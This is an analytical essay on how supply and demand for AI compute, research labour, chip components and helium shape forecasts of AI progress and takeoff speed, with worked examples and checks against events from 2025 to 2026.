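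High pay for a few people makes sense when compute is expensive. A researcher who improves the efficiency of a $50 billion annual compute budget by 0.1% saves $50 million a year. Reports in 2025 that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million are therefore plausible, though Meta denied that anyone received one. 宁明亮Seerning (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that such pay depends on how long the largest companies can keep up their capital spending. If so, pay could fall when the chip boom ends, even without an influx of new researchers.

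A company can grow much faster than the profession. Epoch AI, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that total staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Much hiring only moves people between employers. According to figures that 宁明亮Seerning cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and its researchers had a median tenure of 0.8 years. In China, ByteDance's main model team lost nearly 70 specialists in a year, about 30 of them to Tencent, ChinaTechNews reports.

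A researcher who changes jobs takes along what 华尔街见闻 calls "recipes", such as how to mix training data and which experiments failed. The former colleagues still know most of them, so both companies can now use the knowledge, whereas a company that sells a chip to a rival can no longer use it. Poaching may therefore speed up the industry even without training anyone new, because it spreads very scarce experience. One recruiter estimated that about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining effort.

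Migration can likewise change where research happens much faster than universities can train more people. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced more than 10,000 authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference:

| Share of sampled authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the US | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from a Chinese university | 46% | 57% |
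| Chinese graduates who work in China | 57% | 69% |

The US still gained 2,145 researchers from abroad in the 2025 sample, while China lost 1,729. The think tank attributes China's better retention to its growing AI industry and to tighter American visa rules. Immigration makes a single country's supply of researchers more elastic, and visa limits reduce that elasticity. Migration changes the world total only if the migrants would otherwise have left research or had too little compute.

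### AI systems as research labour

AI systems that write code, run experiments and suggest ideas add to the supply of research labour without waiting for a university. Cunningham and colleagues measure total research effort by combining people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. If *S* is an input's share of research spending and *g* its growth rate in logs, then

growth of research effort = *S*(people)·*g*(people) + *S*(experiments)·*g*(experiments) + *S*(AI researchers)·*g*(AI researchers)

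They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries, but found no data on spending on AI researchers. Suppose the three shares are 30%, 50% and 20%, and that in a normal year staff doubles, compute for experiments grows 3.3-fold and compute for AI researchers grows tenfold:

| Scenario | Growth of research effort in a year |
|---|---|
| All three inputs grow | × 3.5 |
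| Hiring stops | × 2.9 |
| Both kinds of compute stop growing | × 1.2 |

With these illustrative numbers, a halt in compute reduces AI progress far more than a halt in hiring. The formula is only a guide for changes this large, because the spending shares would shift. How far AI labour can replace compute for experiments is a separate question that matters greatly for takeoff speed.

Most of the cost of running an AI agent that does research is chip rental. An agent that did one person's work using eight H100s around the clock would cost about $192,000 a year at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour per chip, which is less than an ordinary researcher in China costs. If a surge in demand for such agents doubled the rental price, the cost would rise to $384,000 and the agent would lose some of its cost advantage over people. Better software could lower the cost again by reducing the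 number of chips each agent needs.

One company can run more AI researchers within days by moving chips from serving users to research. The whole industry can do this too, but it loses revenue, and once it has moved those chips, it needs new ones to add more researchers. In the short run, the supply of AI labour is therefore elastic for any one project but much less so for the industry.

The rise in researchers' pay suggests that AI systems haven't yet made them much less valuable. AI may even have raised the value of people who can choose good problems and direct many agents, though demand for AI was growing fast enough to raise pay anyway. If agents learn to do the whole job, the cost of running one should eventually limit what developers will pay a person. A forecast that adds these agents to the supply of researchers without adding their chips to the demand for compute will count the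 same chips twice.

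## Solving both sides together: three shocks worked through

Once a forecaster has estimates of how buyers and producers respond, working out the effect of a shock takes six steps:

1. Project a baseline for the quantity and price of compute without the shock.
2. Choose a demand elasticity, a supply elasticity for existing plants, a larger one that includes new plants, and the lead time before those plants open.
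3. Write the shock as a shift in demand or supply, in logs.
4. Solve for price and quantity using the short-run supply elasticity and the formula from the first section.
5. When the lead time ends, add the capacity that producers began building after the shock, and solve again.
6. Convert the resulting path of compute into capability.

The examples below assume, for illustration, a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.2 for the first three years and 2 after that. Quantity means the compute in use, price means the rent for it, and all changes are relative to the baseline.

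Supply can respond a little even before new plants open. CNAS reports that Meta will run some older data centres for longer because it can't get enough new servers. Three years may be too short a lead time for new plants. SemiWiki, a semiconductor news site, quotes TSMC's C. C. Wei as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output.

### Demand doubles

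Suppose every buyer wants twice as much compute at the old price:

| Forecast | Quantity | Price | AI milestones arrive earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, first three years | +12% | +78% | 1 month |
| Two-sided, after three years | +59% | +26% | 4 months |
| Fixed supply | No change | +100% | 0 |
| Unlimited supply | +100% | No change | 6 months |

The forecast that assumes fixed supply gets quantity almost right in the first year but is badly wrong by the fourth. The forecast that assumes unlimited supply becomes more accurate over time but still overstates the long-run gain.

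To get the actual quantity and price, multiply these changes by the baseline. If compute would have tripled in a year while its price fell by 30%, then with the surge compute grows 3.4-fold and its price rises by 25%.

The last column uses Whitfill and colleagues' rule that the time horizon grows in proportion to research and training compute, with their multiplier of about 0.89 and a doubling time of seven months. These are the eventual effects, because extra experiments take time to produce better algorithms.

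The conversion also assumes that research gets its usual share of compute, but that share depends on whose demand rose. Suppose serving users and research each take half of all compute, and demand doubles because users want three times as much while research budgets stay the same. The price still rises by 78%, so a research budget buys 44% less compute. Milestones then arrive about five months later, even though total compute has grown. Once the new plants open, the delay shrinks to two months. A company might protect its research by raising the budget, but a forecast that converts total compute directly into capability would miss this delay.

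### A fifth of capacity disappears

If the industry loses a fifth of its capacity, quantity falls by 17% and the price rises by 20%. After three years, quantity is 7% below the baseline and the price is 8% above it. Under the same capability rule, the loss delays milestones by less than two months at first and by about three weeks in the long run.

The long-run figures apply only if the loss makes compute permanently harder to produce, as a lasting export ban might. If an earthquake destroys factories that companies can rebuild at the old cost, quantity and price return to the baseline once the replacements open. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether a shock shifts the long-run supply curve or only the short-run one.

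The effect also depends on what the shock destroys. If it hits chip factories instead of data centres, the chips already in use keep running, so total compute falls by a smaller percentage than chip production. If a year's new chips normally make up 60% of the compute in use at the end of that year, a 17% fall in chip production reduces the total by about 10%.

### Helium and the Iran war

Chipmakers use helium, a byproduct of natural gas production, to cool wafers and detect leaks. Qatar supplied about 30% of the world's helium until March 2026, when Iranian attacks stopped production at its main plant and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. In *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, Petroni and Orru reported in June that TSMC expected no significant impact and that other large chipmakers were operating normally. Anyone who put a 30% loss of capacity into the formulas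 for compute would instead have predicted a serious chip shortage.

To predict this, the method would have needed an accurate figure for the helium shortage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI economy runs on helium*, gives world supply in 2025 as 184 million cubic metres and demand as 170 million. Without Qatar's 30% share, supply would be about 129 million, 24% below demand.

Chipmakers would cut their helium use very little in a shortage. They use about a quarter of all helium, but it makes up only 0.5% to 1% of their production costs, according to the credit rating agency Fitch, cited in IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*. By the rule for derived demand, their elasticity of demand for helium is at most about 0.01. If the price of helium tripled, they would use only about 1% less, and their costs would rise by 1% to 2%. With a supply elasticity of 0.2, a 2% cost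 increase reduces chip output by about 0.3%.

Other users would have to cut their use by about a third to absorb nearly all the shortage. If suppliers had cut every customer's deliveries by the same percentage, chipmakers would have received 24% less helium. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) explains that there is no affordable substitute, so chip output could have fallen by almost as much. The effect on chip output depended far more on how suppliers divided the helium than on the size of the global loss.

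Stored helium can also offset a shortfall. A storage cavern that opened in Texas in 2025 can hold more than 85 million cubic metres, which would have covered the whole shortfall for two years if the cavern had been full. Its capacity is public, but a forecaster would need to know how much helium it held. Liquid helium in containers keeps for only about 45 days, so companies without access to a cavern can't stockpile much.

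Helium prices are a poor guide to the size of the shock. The Chinese news agency Cailian Press reported in *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026) that spot prices had tripled by October. But most chipmakers buy on contract, and Fitch expected contract prices to rise by only 20% to 40%.

A forecaster also has to estimate how long the disruption will last. Qatar's plant resumed some production in the second half of 2026 but needs at least three years to recover fully. Governments can also ease or worsen a shortage. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that Russia restricted helium exports in April, and that the US named helium a critical material in October, which made more financing available to producers.

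In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) used much of this information and correctly predicted no severe disruption, because chipmakers had reserves, recycling and other suppliers, and could outbid other industries. It also warned that a single missing input could stop a production line. That risk remains, and Marketplace reports that one of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, has since restricted its deliveries.

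### Demand falls back as new plants open

Return to the demand surge, and suppose that demand drops to its old level just as the new plants open. Producers had expected a price 26% above the baseline. Of the long-run supply elasticity of 2, existing plants account for 0.2 and new plants for 1.8, so producers expanded capacity by

1.26^1.8 ≈ 1.52

or 52%. They can't undo this expansion, so the short-run elasticity of 0.2 applies again. The price falls to 29% below the baseline, and quantity is 41% above it.

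Using the long-run elasticity for the fall in demand would be a mistake, because price and quantity would then return to the baseline, as if the new factories no longer existed.

Producers lose money in this bust, but AI developers with intact budgets get cheap compute. If research keeps its share, milestones arrive about three months earlier than without the boom. A bust that also cut research budgets could easily cancel this gain.

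The result is much worse if producers expected the first-year price, 78% above the baseline, to last, as in the cobweb model. They would then have built 183% more capacity, enough to push the price to 25% below the baseline even if demand had stayed at twice its old level. With demand back at its old level, the price falls to 58% below the baseline.

How long the glut lasts depends on how fast demand normally grows. If demand grows 2.5-fold a year and producers stop expanding, it catches up with 52% extra capacity in about five months. If demand grows only 20% a year, catching up takes more than two years.

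### When every chip needs every part

So far, we have treated compute as a single good with one supply curve. But a finished AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging in fixed proportions, and extra memory can't replace missing packaging. According to CNAS, a packaging shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

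Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components in late 2025 and packaging 15%. Suppose, then, that the parts for one chip normally cost $100, of which $63 is for memory, $15 for packaging and $22 for everything else. Suppliers sell at these prices until they run out of capacity, and then the scarcest part rises in price until buyers want only as many chips as the industry can make. Buyers spend $10,000 at first, for 100 chips, and then double their budget:

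| Situation | Packaging capacity | Memory capacity | Chips made | Cost of parts per chip | Part in short supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 110 | 130 | 100 | $100 | None |
| Budgets double | 110 | 130 | 110 | $182 | Packaging, at 6.5 times its normal price |
| Packaging expands | 150 | 130 | 130 | $154 | Memory, at 1.9 times its normal price |
| Memory expands | 150 | 180 | 150 | $133 | Packaging again, at 3.2 times its normal price |

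A 36% expansion of packaging produces only 18% more chips, because memory runs out first. Once the packaging shortage ends, the packaging company can no longer charge a high price, and the memory makers collect the profit instead. If memory had expanded first, the industry would have made no extra chips.

The same order of events occurred in 2024 and 2025, when packaging became easier to get and memory became scarce.

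In reality, suppliers rarely have a sharp limit. If each part *i* has a supply elasticity *eᵢ* and a share *Sᵢ* of the total cost, the elasticity of the finished product for small changes is given by

1/*e* = *S*₁/*e*₁ + *S*₂/*e*₂ + …

With an elasticity of 0.1 for memory and 1 for the other parts, the sum is 6.3 + 0.37, so *e* is 0.15. Making the other parts available without limit raises *e* only to 0.16, while doubling memory's elasticity to 0.2 raises it to 0.28.

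A cheap input can matter as much as an expensive one if its supply barely responds to price. Electricity is about 7% of the cost of compute. If its supply elasticity were as low as the 0.013 estimated from PJM's auctions, and every other input had an elasticity of 0.2, the combined supply elasticity of compute would be 0.1, half of what it would be with unlimited electricity. This is an extreme case because on-site generators can also supply power, but it shows why cost shares alone don't identify the binding constraint.

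### Why the slowest growth rate is not enough

A teaching model from Stanford handles several inputs in a simpler way. It assigns each a fixed growth rate and assumes that usable compute grows as fast as the slowest:

| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Chip production | 45% |
| Network connections | 35% |
| Memory bandwidth | 28% |
| Energy capacity | 15% |
| Demand for compute | 310% |

Energy limits supply growth to 15%, which is 295 percentage points below demand growth. The model does correctly show that a shortage of one input can limit total supply, and that the supplier of the scarce input can charge the most.

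The slowest-growing input may not be the one in short supply, because scarcity depends on each input's level as well as its growth rate. If there is twice as much power as today's chips need, and chips grow by 45% a year and power by 15%, power won't run short for three years. Until then, compute can grow by 45% a year.

The growth rates also aren't directly comparable, because energy capacity is measured in watts and demand in computing operations. If chips do 40% more work per watt each year, as Epoch AI estimates, 15% more power supports 61% more computing. Energy would then no longer be the slowest-growing factor.

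The model also leaves out prices. At its growth rates, after one year buyers would want 3.6 times as much compute at the original price as suppliers could provide. With a demand elasticity of 1, the price would have to rise 3.6-fold in the first year and 45-fold over three years. Long before that, companies would pay for more power plants, and energy supply would grow faster than 15%. The model defines demand as the compute people actually consume, which can't grow by 310% a year while supply grows by 15%, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

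Stanford calls the model a "pedagogical toy" and acknowledges that its factors affect one another, but two of its suggested exercises don't work as described. Raising chip growth to 80% doesn't move the bottleneck to energy, because energy is already the bottleneck at the default settings. Lowering demand growth to 100% doesn't let supply catch up, because supply grows at only 15%.

### Which elasticity matters most

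The table covers the whole compute market again and shows how the effects of doubled demand change when one assumption varies at a time. The elasticities range from half to twice their original values, and the lead time from three to five years, in line with Wei's estimate.

| Assumption that varies | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in quantity, original assumptions** | **+12%** | **+59%** | **+59%** |
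| Short-run supply elasticity, 0.1 to 0.4 | +7% to +22% | No effect | No effect |
| Long-run supply elasticity, 1 to 4 | No effect | +41% to +74% | +41% to +74% |
| Demand elasticity, 0.5 to 2 | +7% to +22% | +41% to +74% | +41% to +74% |
| Lead time, 3 to 5 years | No effect | +12% to +59% | No effect |
| **Change in price, original assumptions** | **+78%** | **+26%** | **+26%** |
| Short-run supply elasticity, 0.1 to 0.4 | +64% to +88% | No effect | No effect |
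| Long-run supply elasticity, 1 to 4 | No effect | +15% to +41% | +15% to +41% |
| Demand elasticity, 0.5 to 2 | +37% to +169% | +19% to +32% | +19% to +32% |
| Lead time, 3 to 5 years | No effect | +26% to +78% | No effect |

The price change depends on the sum of the demand and supply elasticities, so the larger one has more influence. Buyers can adjust more than producers at first, so the demand elasticity matters most after one year, but by year five producers can adjust more and the long-run supply elasticity matters most.

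The change in quantity depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities, so doubling the supply elasticity has the same effect as halving the demand elasticity. A forecaster should therefore focus on narrowing down whichever elasticity is less certain in percentage terms. In the short run, that could well be the demand elasticity, since estimates for AI tokens ranged from 0.2 to 1. With a demand elasticity of 0.2, doubled demand would raise quantity by 41% in the first year and push the price to 5.7 times the baseline.

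After three years, quantity depends more on whether the new plants have opened than on either elasticity. If the plants are late, quantity is only 12% above the baseline instead of 59%. For a three-year forecast, checking construction schedules is probably more useful than refining either elasticity estimate.

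## Checking the forecast against events

A forecaster can test a model before relying on it by choosing a past cut-off date and using only what people knew then to predict later events. A forecast that models both supply and demand should predict the price and quantity of compute as well as AI capability, because a model can get capability right by luck. For example, if it overstates chip supply and understates algorithmic progress, the two errors might cancel out for a few years.

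The forecaster should also extend a simple trend from the same cut-off date. If the model is no more accurate than the trend, its extra elasticities aren't improving the forecast.

### A forecast frozen in October 2025

Take the rise in one-year H100 rents from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and suppose a forecaster had expected a fall to $1.50. OpenAI's compute spending had been growing 2.2-fold a year before the company committed to tripling it. If every buyer did the same, the unexpected part of demand was log(3/2.2), or 0.31. With a supply elasticity of 0.2 and a demand elasticity of 1, this raises rents by 29%:

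| Method | Rent in March 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | $1.70 | 28% too low |
| Two-sided, expecting budgets to grow 2.2-fold | $1.50 | 36% too low |
| Two-sided, knowing that budgets would triple | $1.94 | 17% too low |

With only October's information, the two-sided model does worse than assuming no change. The last row, though not a real forecast, shows that failing to foresee the change in demand caused more than half of the error. The rest could come from wrong elasticities or from the rise in memory costs. For this check, the forecaster has to take the change in demand from budgets or orders, because inferring it from rents would make the test circular.

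The model also predicts 5% more compute than the baseline, a difference too small to check. Epoch AI considers its quarterly estimates of chip components less reliable than its annual ones.

### Choosing a measure of capability

Forecasts that simply extend a past trend can also fail. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. It has since risen by about 14 points a year, so a trend fitted to earlier data would have been about 13 points too low after two years.

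The result also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration in one of its four metrics, WeirdML V2, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Success on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario's forecast was more than 110 times each company's figure. At a doubling time of seven months, a 33-fold gap equals about three years of progress. But the companies' data cover messier work than the benchmark does, so a forecast could predict benchmark results accurately and still mislead someone planning for deployment.

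### The record from 2023 to 2026

Several forecasters expected compute to grow more slowly. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* suggested that reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scored attempts at tasks, might be harder to scale up than pretraining. This could slow the growth of training compute, at least briefly. Epoch AI's essay on lead times, also from 2025, predicted a longer slowdown in developers' total compute.

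| Date | Forecast or plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | TSMC and the large memory makers invest less than in 2022 | Chips and memory were scarce in 2026 |
| Early 2025 | TSMC expects AI demand to grow 50% a year | In November 2025, its chief executive put demand at about three times what it could make |
| May 2025 | Redwood Research: growth in training compute may slow | Epoch AI still put it at fivefold a year in November 2026 |
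| 2025 | Epoch AI: longer lead times will slow developers' total compute | OpenAI planned to triple its spending in 2026 |
| October 2025 | SK Hynix expects HBM to stay tight through 2027 | A year later, it expected the wider memory shortage to last through 2030 |

The suppliers in the table all underestimated demand, but after the pandemic, chipmakers overestimated it and ended up with idle factories. A forecaster therefore shouldn't simply adjust suppliers' plans upward.

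OpenAI's spending figures alone don't refute Epoch AI's forecast, because the price of compute also changes. Epoch AI calculated the 2.2-fold growth in compute from OpenAI's spending, which rose from about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. If compute was getting 30% cheaper each year, the 2025 spending bought 3.1 times as much. If OpenAI then paid rents 38% higher in 2026, tripling its budget would buy only 2.2 times as much. Its compute would have grown more slowly than the year before, even though its spending grew faster. This is an extreme case, because long contracts and newer chips probably protected OpenAI from most of the price rise.

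The trend in training compute doesn't show whether the forecast was right. The essay allowed fivefold annual growth to continue for another year or two, and Epoch AI's figure is an average since 2020, which could hide a slowdown in a single year. If compute had grown fivefold in five of six years and threefold in the other, the average would still be 4.6-fold a year.

### TSMC's equipment needs nearly doubled

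In early September 2026, TSMC revealed that its plans had fallen behind demand. Its estimate of quarterly equipment purchases had risen to about 1.9 times its December 2025 forecast, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (Sept. 3)* (2026). TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026) dates the new estimate to July.

Reports differ on who said this. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's *Liberty Times*, names Cliff Hou. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Buildout Fall Short as AI Chip Demand Doubles Equipment Orders* (2026), a summary drafted with AI, names "Co-COO, C.C. Wei". But Wei is the chief executive, so the speaker was almost certainly Hou. A Focus Taiwan (2026) photograph shows Hou, the deputy co-chief operating officer, on 2 September with the chairman of Unimicron, who TrendForce says spoke at the same event.

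The 90% increase is in TSMC's estimate of the equipment it needs, not in what it has bought or installed. Its capital budget for 2026 rose by only about 15% over the year. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by 5% to 9% a year. If December's plan was for normal growth and equipment needs are proportional to new capacity, getting all the equipment would raise that growth to roughly 10% to 17%.

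Epoch AI estimates that a major factory upgrade takes two years, including 12 to 18 months for the machines to arrive, so most of the extra chips from machines TSMC added to its plans in July 2026 would come in 2028. Caixin also reports a shortage of experienced construction workers.

The number of factories is a poor substitute for this calculation. TrendForce reports that TSMC is building nearly 20 at once, compared with the usual four or five, while IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026) includes packaging plants in its total. Neither report gives the factories' capacity.

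### Faster pretraining progress during a chip shortage

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence of a sudden improvement in pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes that developers use this measure in shared safety standards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. The model assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next in a text, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logs of these probabilities, so lower is better.

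Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the loss of 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. All the models were tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The average probability (geometric mean) given to the correct token therefore rose by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. They left an unreleased internal model out of this calculation. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

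The sevenfold acceleration seems awkward for forecasts that tie capability to compute, because chips were scarce in 2026. Extra compute alone can't plausibly explain it. In the usual scaling laws, each further tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. Even without these diminishing returns, the logarithm of compute would have to grow seven times as fast, so growth of fivefold a year would have to become about 78,000-fold a year.

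#### Was OpenAI catching up?

The earlier rate may have been unusually low. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once.

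If so, the recent rate is temporary. If the slow period lasted three and a half years and the fast one nine months, loss fell by an average of 0.046 a year over the two periods, only about twice the earlier rate. Anthropic's data fit this explanation. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 and that its acceleration that year was less clear than OpenAI's. But the two companies used different test data, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

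#### What the data can't separate

OpenAI didn't publish the compute used for each model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Even during an industry-wide shortage, OpenAI could have done larger runs by outbidding rivals or moving chips from other uses.

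Better data could also explain part of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. In OpenAI's case, training on more code could have lowered the loss on its code test without improving other skills as much.

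The measurement may be flawed. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and the test set is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning doesn't affect the loss because it happens after pretraining.

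Neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching break in 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, a skill that raises scores on these indices but that pretraining loss doesn't measure. A forecaster therefore has no reason yet to multiply capability growth by seven, but should allow for a wider range of algorithmic progress.

#### How a company could separate them

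Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a suitable test with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3×10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. The company then uses the new algorithms to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ operations. The old algorithms would need 2.5×10²⁵ to match it, so at the 2025 scale the new ones are only 2.5 times as efficient.

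Some algorithms help more in larger training runs, so a forecast that treats algorithmic progress as separate from compute can underestimate how much a compute shortage slows AI progress. In Davidson's example, effective compute grows tenfold when training compute triples. If training compute stayed constant, effective compute would grow 2.5-fold, rather than the 3.3-fold such a forecast would predict.

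Algorithmic progress also affects the chip market. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute prices should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. Better models make each chip more valuable, so rapid progress can help cause a shortage.

### Common errors

| Error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Counting growth in spending as growth in chips | Spending rises faster than deliveries, and prices rise |
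| Counting announced capacity as built | Opening dates are missing or slipping, and output doesn't rise |
| Applying a short-run elasticity to the long run | After new plants open, quantity is repeatedly higher and price lower than the forecast |
| Mistaking a moved constraint for a solved one | One part becomes easier to buy, but finished chips don't become more plentiful |

Partly built chips can cause the second error on a smaller scale. At the end of September 2025, some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had used wafers but still lacked memory and packaging. Epoch AI's component data include those wafers as used, so adding those wafers to the compute supply would count chips that nobody could run yet.

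The next constraint may be substrates, the boards that connect packaged chips to the rest of a server. TrendForce reports that Unimicron, which makes them, has severely limited capacity and relies on small and medium-sized Japanese suppliers for important tools and materials. Packaging could also fall behind again. The industry association SEMI expects sales of packaging equipment to grow by 9.2% in 2026, down from 19.6% in 2025.

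### Indicators worth tracking

The thresholds in this table are rough judgements:

| Indicator | Recent reading | When to change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| H100 rent in actual transactions | $2.74 an hour in October 2026 | If rent falls 20% below its forecast path, raise supply if there is more compute than expected, or lower demand if there is less |
| Opening dates of new factories | TSMC's next 3 nm factory is due in the first half of 2027 | If openings slip by six months, use the short-run elasticity for six months longer |
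| Spending on memory equipment | Over $50 billion in 2026, up 29% | If growth stops, lower memory supply from about two years later |
| Delivered chips waiting for power | Supermicro reported delays in August 2026 | If the backlog grows faster than deliveries, treat electricity as the binding constraint |
| Compute used in the largest training runs | Growing fivefold a year | If it less than triples in a year, lower the capability forecast |

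SEMI's equipment figure gives the earliest warning about supply, while rents react fastest to a change in demand. TSMC's monthly sales are also useful because they come out within days. TSMC (2026) reported that sales in August were 53.3% higher than a year earlier, compared with 39.3% for the first eight months of the year. TSMC's prices have changed little, so most of this growth came from selling more chips or more advanced ones. If sales growth slowed while rents stayed high, the likely cause would be a limit on production rather than a fall in demand.

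## What responsive supply implies for takeoff speed

AI can speed up its own development by finding better algorithms, helping design better chips, and earning money that pays for more chips and power. Each creates a feedback loop, because the better AI that results can do more of the same. These loops largely determine takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capabilities rise once AI contributes substantially to its own development.

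A chip shortage affects each loop differently. The software loop can run on chips that companies already own.

The chip-design loop needs factories, but it doesn't necessarily need additional ones. Suppose a new design gets 10% more computing from the same wafers, memory and packaging. Buyers with fixed budgets then buy the same number of chips at the same price per chip, so they get 10% more computing whatever the elasticity of supply. The main obstacle is delay, because a chip takes years to design and a new design improves only new purchases. If chips bought during a year would otherwise make up 60% of the compute in use at the end of it, a 10% better design raises that total by only 6%.

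Scarce supply does most damage to the revenue loop, which also drives GATE's forecasts of explosive economic growth.

### When progress sustains its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency keeps rising without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour. Automating research is not enough to cause this, because even fully automated research slows down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. This contrasts with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion.

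Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient, and the more capable AI systems that result speed up discovery by 0.4%. Earlier discoveries also affect later ones directly, by giving researchers something to build on or by using up the easy ideas. Suppose the net effect adds another 0.3%. Discovery then speeds up by 0.7%, so the total strength of the feedback loops is 0.7. Because discovery speeds up by less than the 1% rise in efficiency, the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls. The growth rate would stay constant if the total were exactly 1 and rise if it were higher.

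Cunningham and colleagues find the strength of a longer loop by multiplying the elasticities of its steps, then add the loops' strengths together. When they include revenue, they use an equivalent rule and divide the combined strength of the loops that run through research by one minus the direct effect. In the example, this gives 0.4/(1 − 0.3) = 0.57, which is again below 1.

A total slightly above 1 doesn't mean a sudden explosion. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, derived a limit on how long runaway growth would take. If the total strength is *p* and growth starts at a rate *g*, in logs per year, capability would become infinite within

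1/[*g*·(*p* − 1)] years

When *g* is 1, this is ten years if *p* is 1.1 and two years if *p* is 1.5. Nothing becomes infinite in practice, and the paper derives conditions under which limits on power, memory or bandwidth rule out runaway growth.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimated only the software loop. Its strength is the product of three numbers:

- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
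- **The return to efficiency** is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each unit of effective compute in logs, or about 4.5 points per doubling.
- **The return to capability** is the extra research effort that one more ECI point provides. Nobody has measured it directly.

The product exceeds 1 only if the return to capability is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

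The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9% per point, which implies a software loop strength of about 0.56.

Both percentages are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues consider the staff's own estimate of a fourfold gain very likely too high, and it covers people's work rather than the whole research process. On the other hand, they think the return is rising, and an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase.

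The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. The paper's highest estimate is tenfold a year. If that is the true rate and research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7% and the software loop already passes the test. If the rate is 1.5-fold a year, the threshold exceeds 40%.

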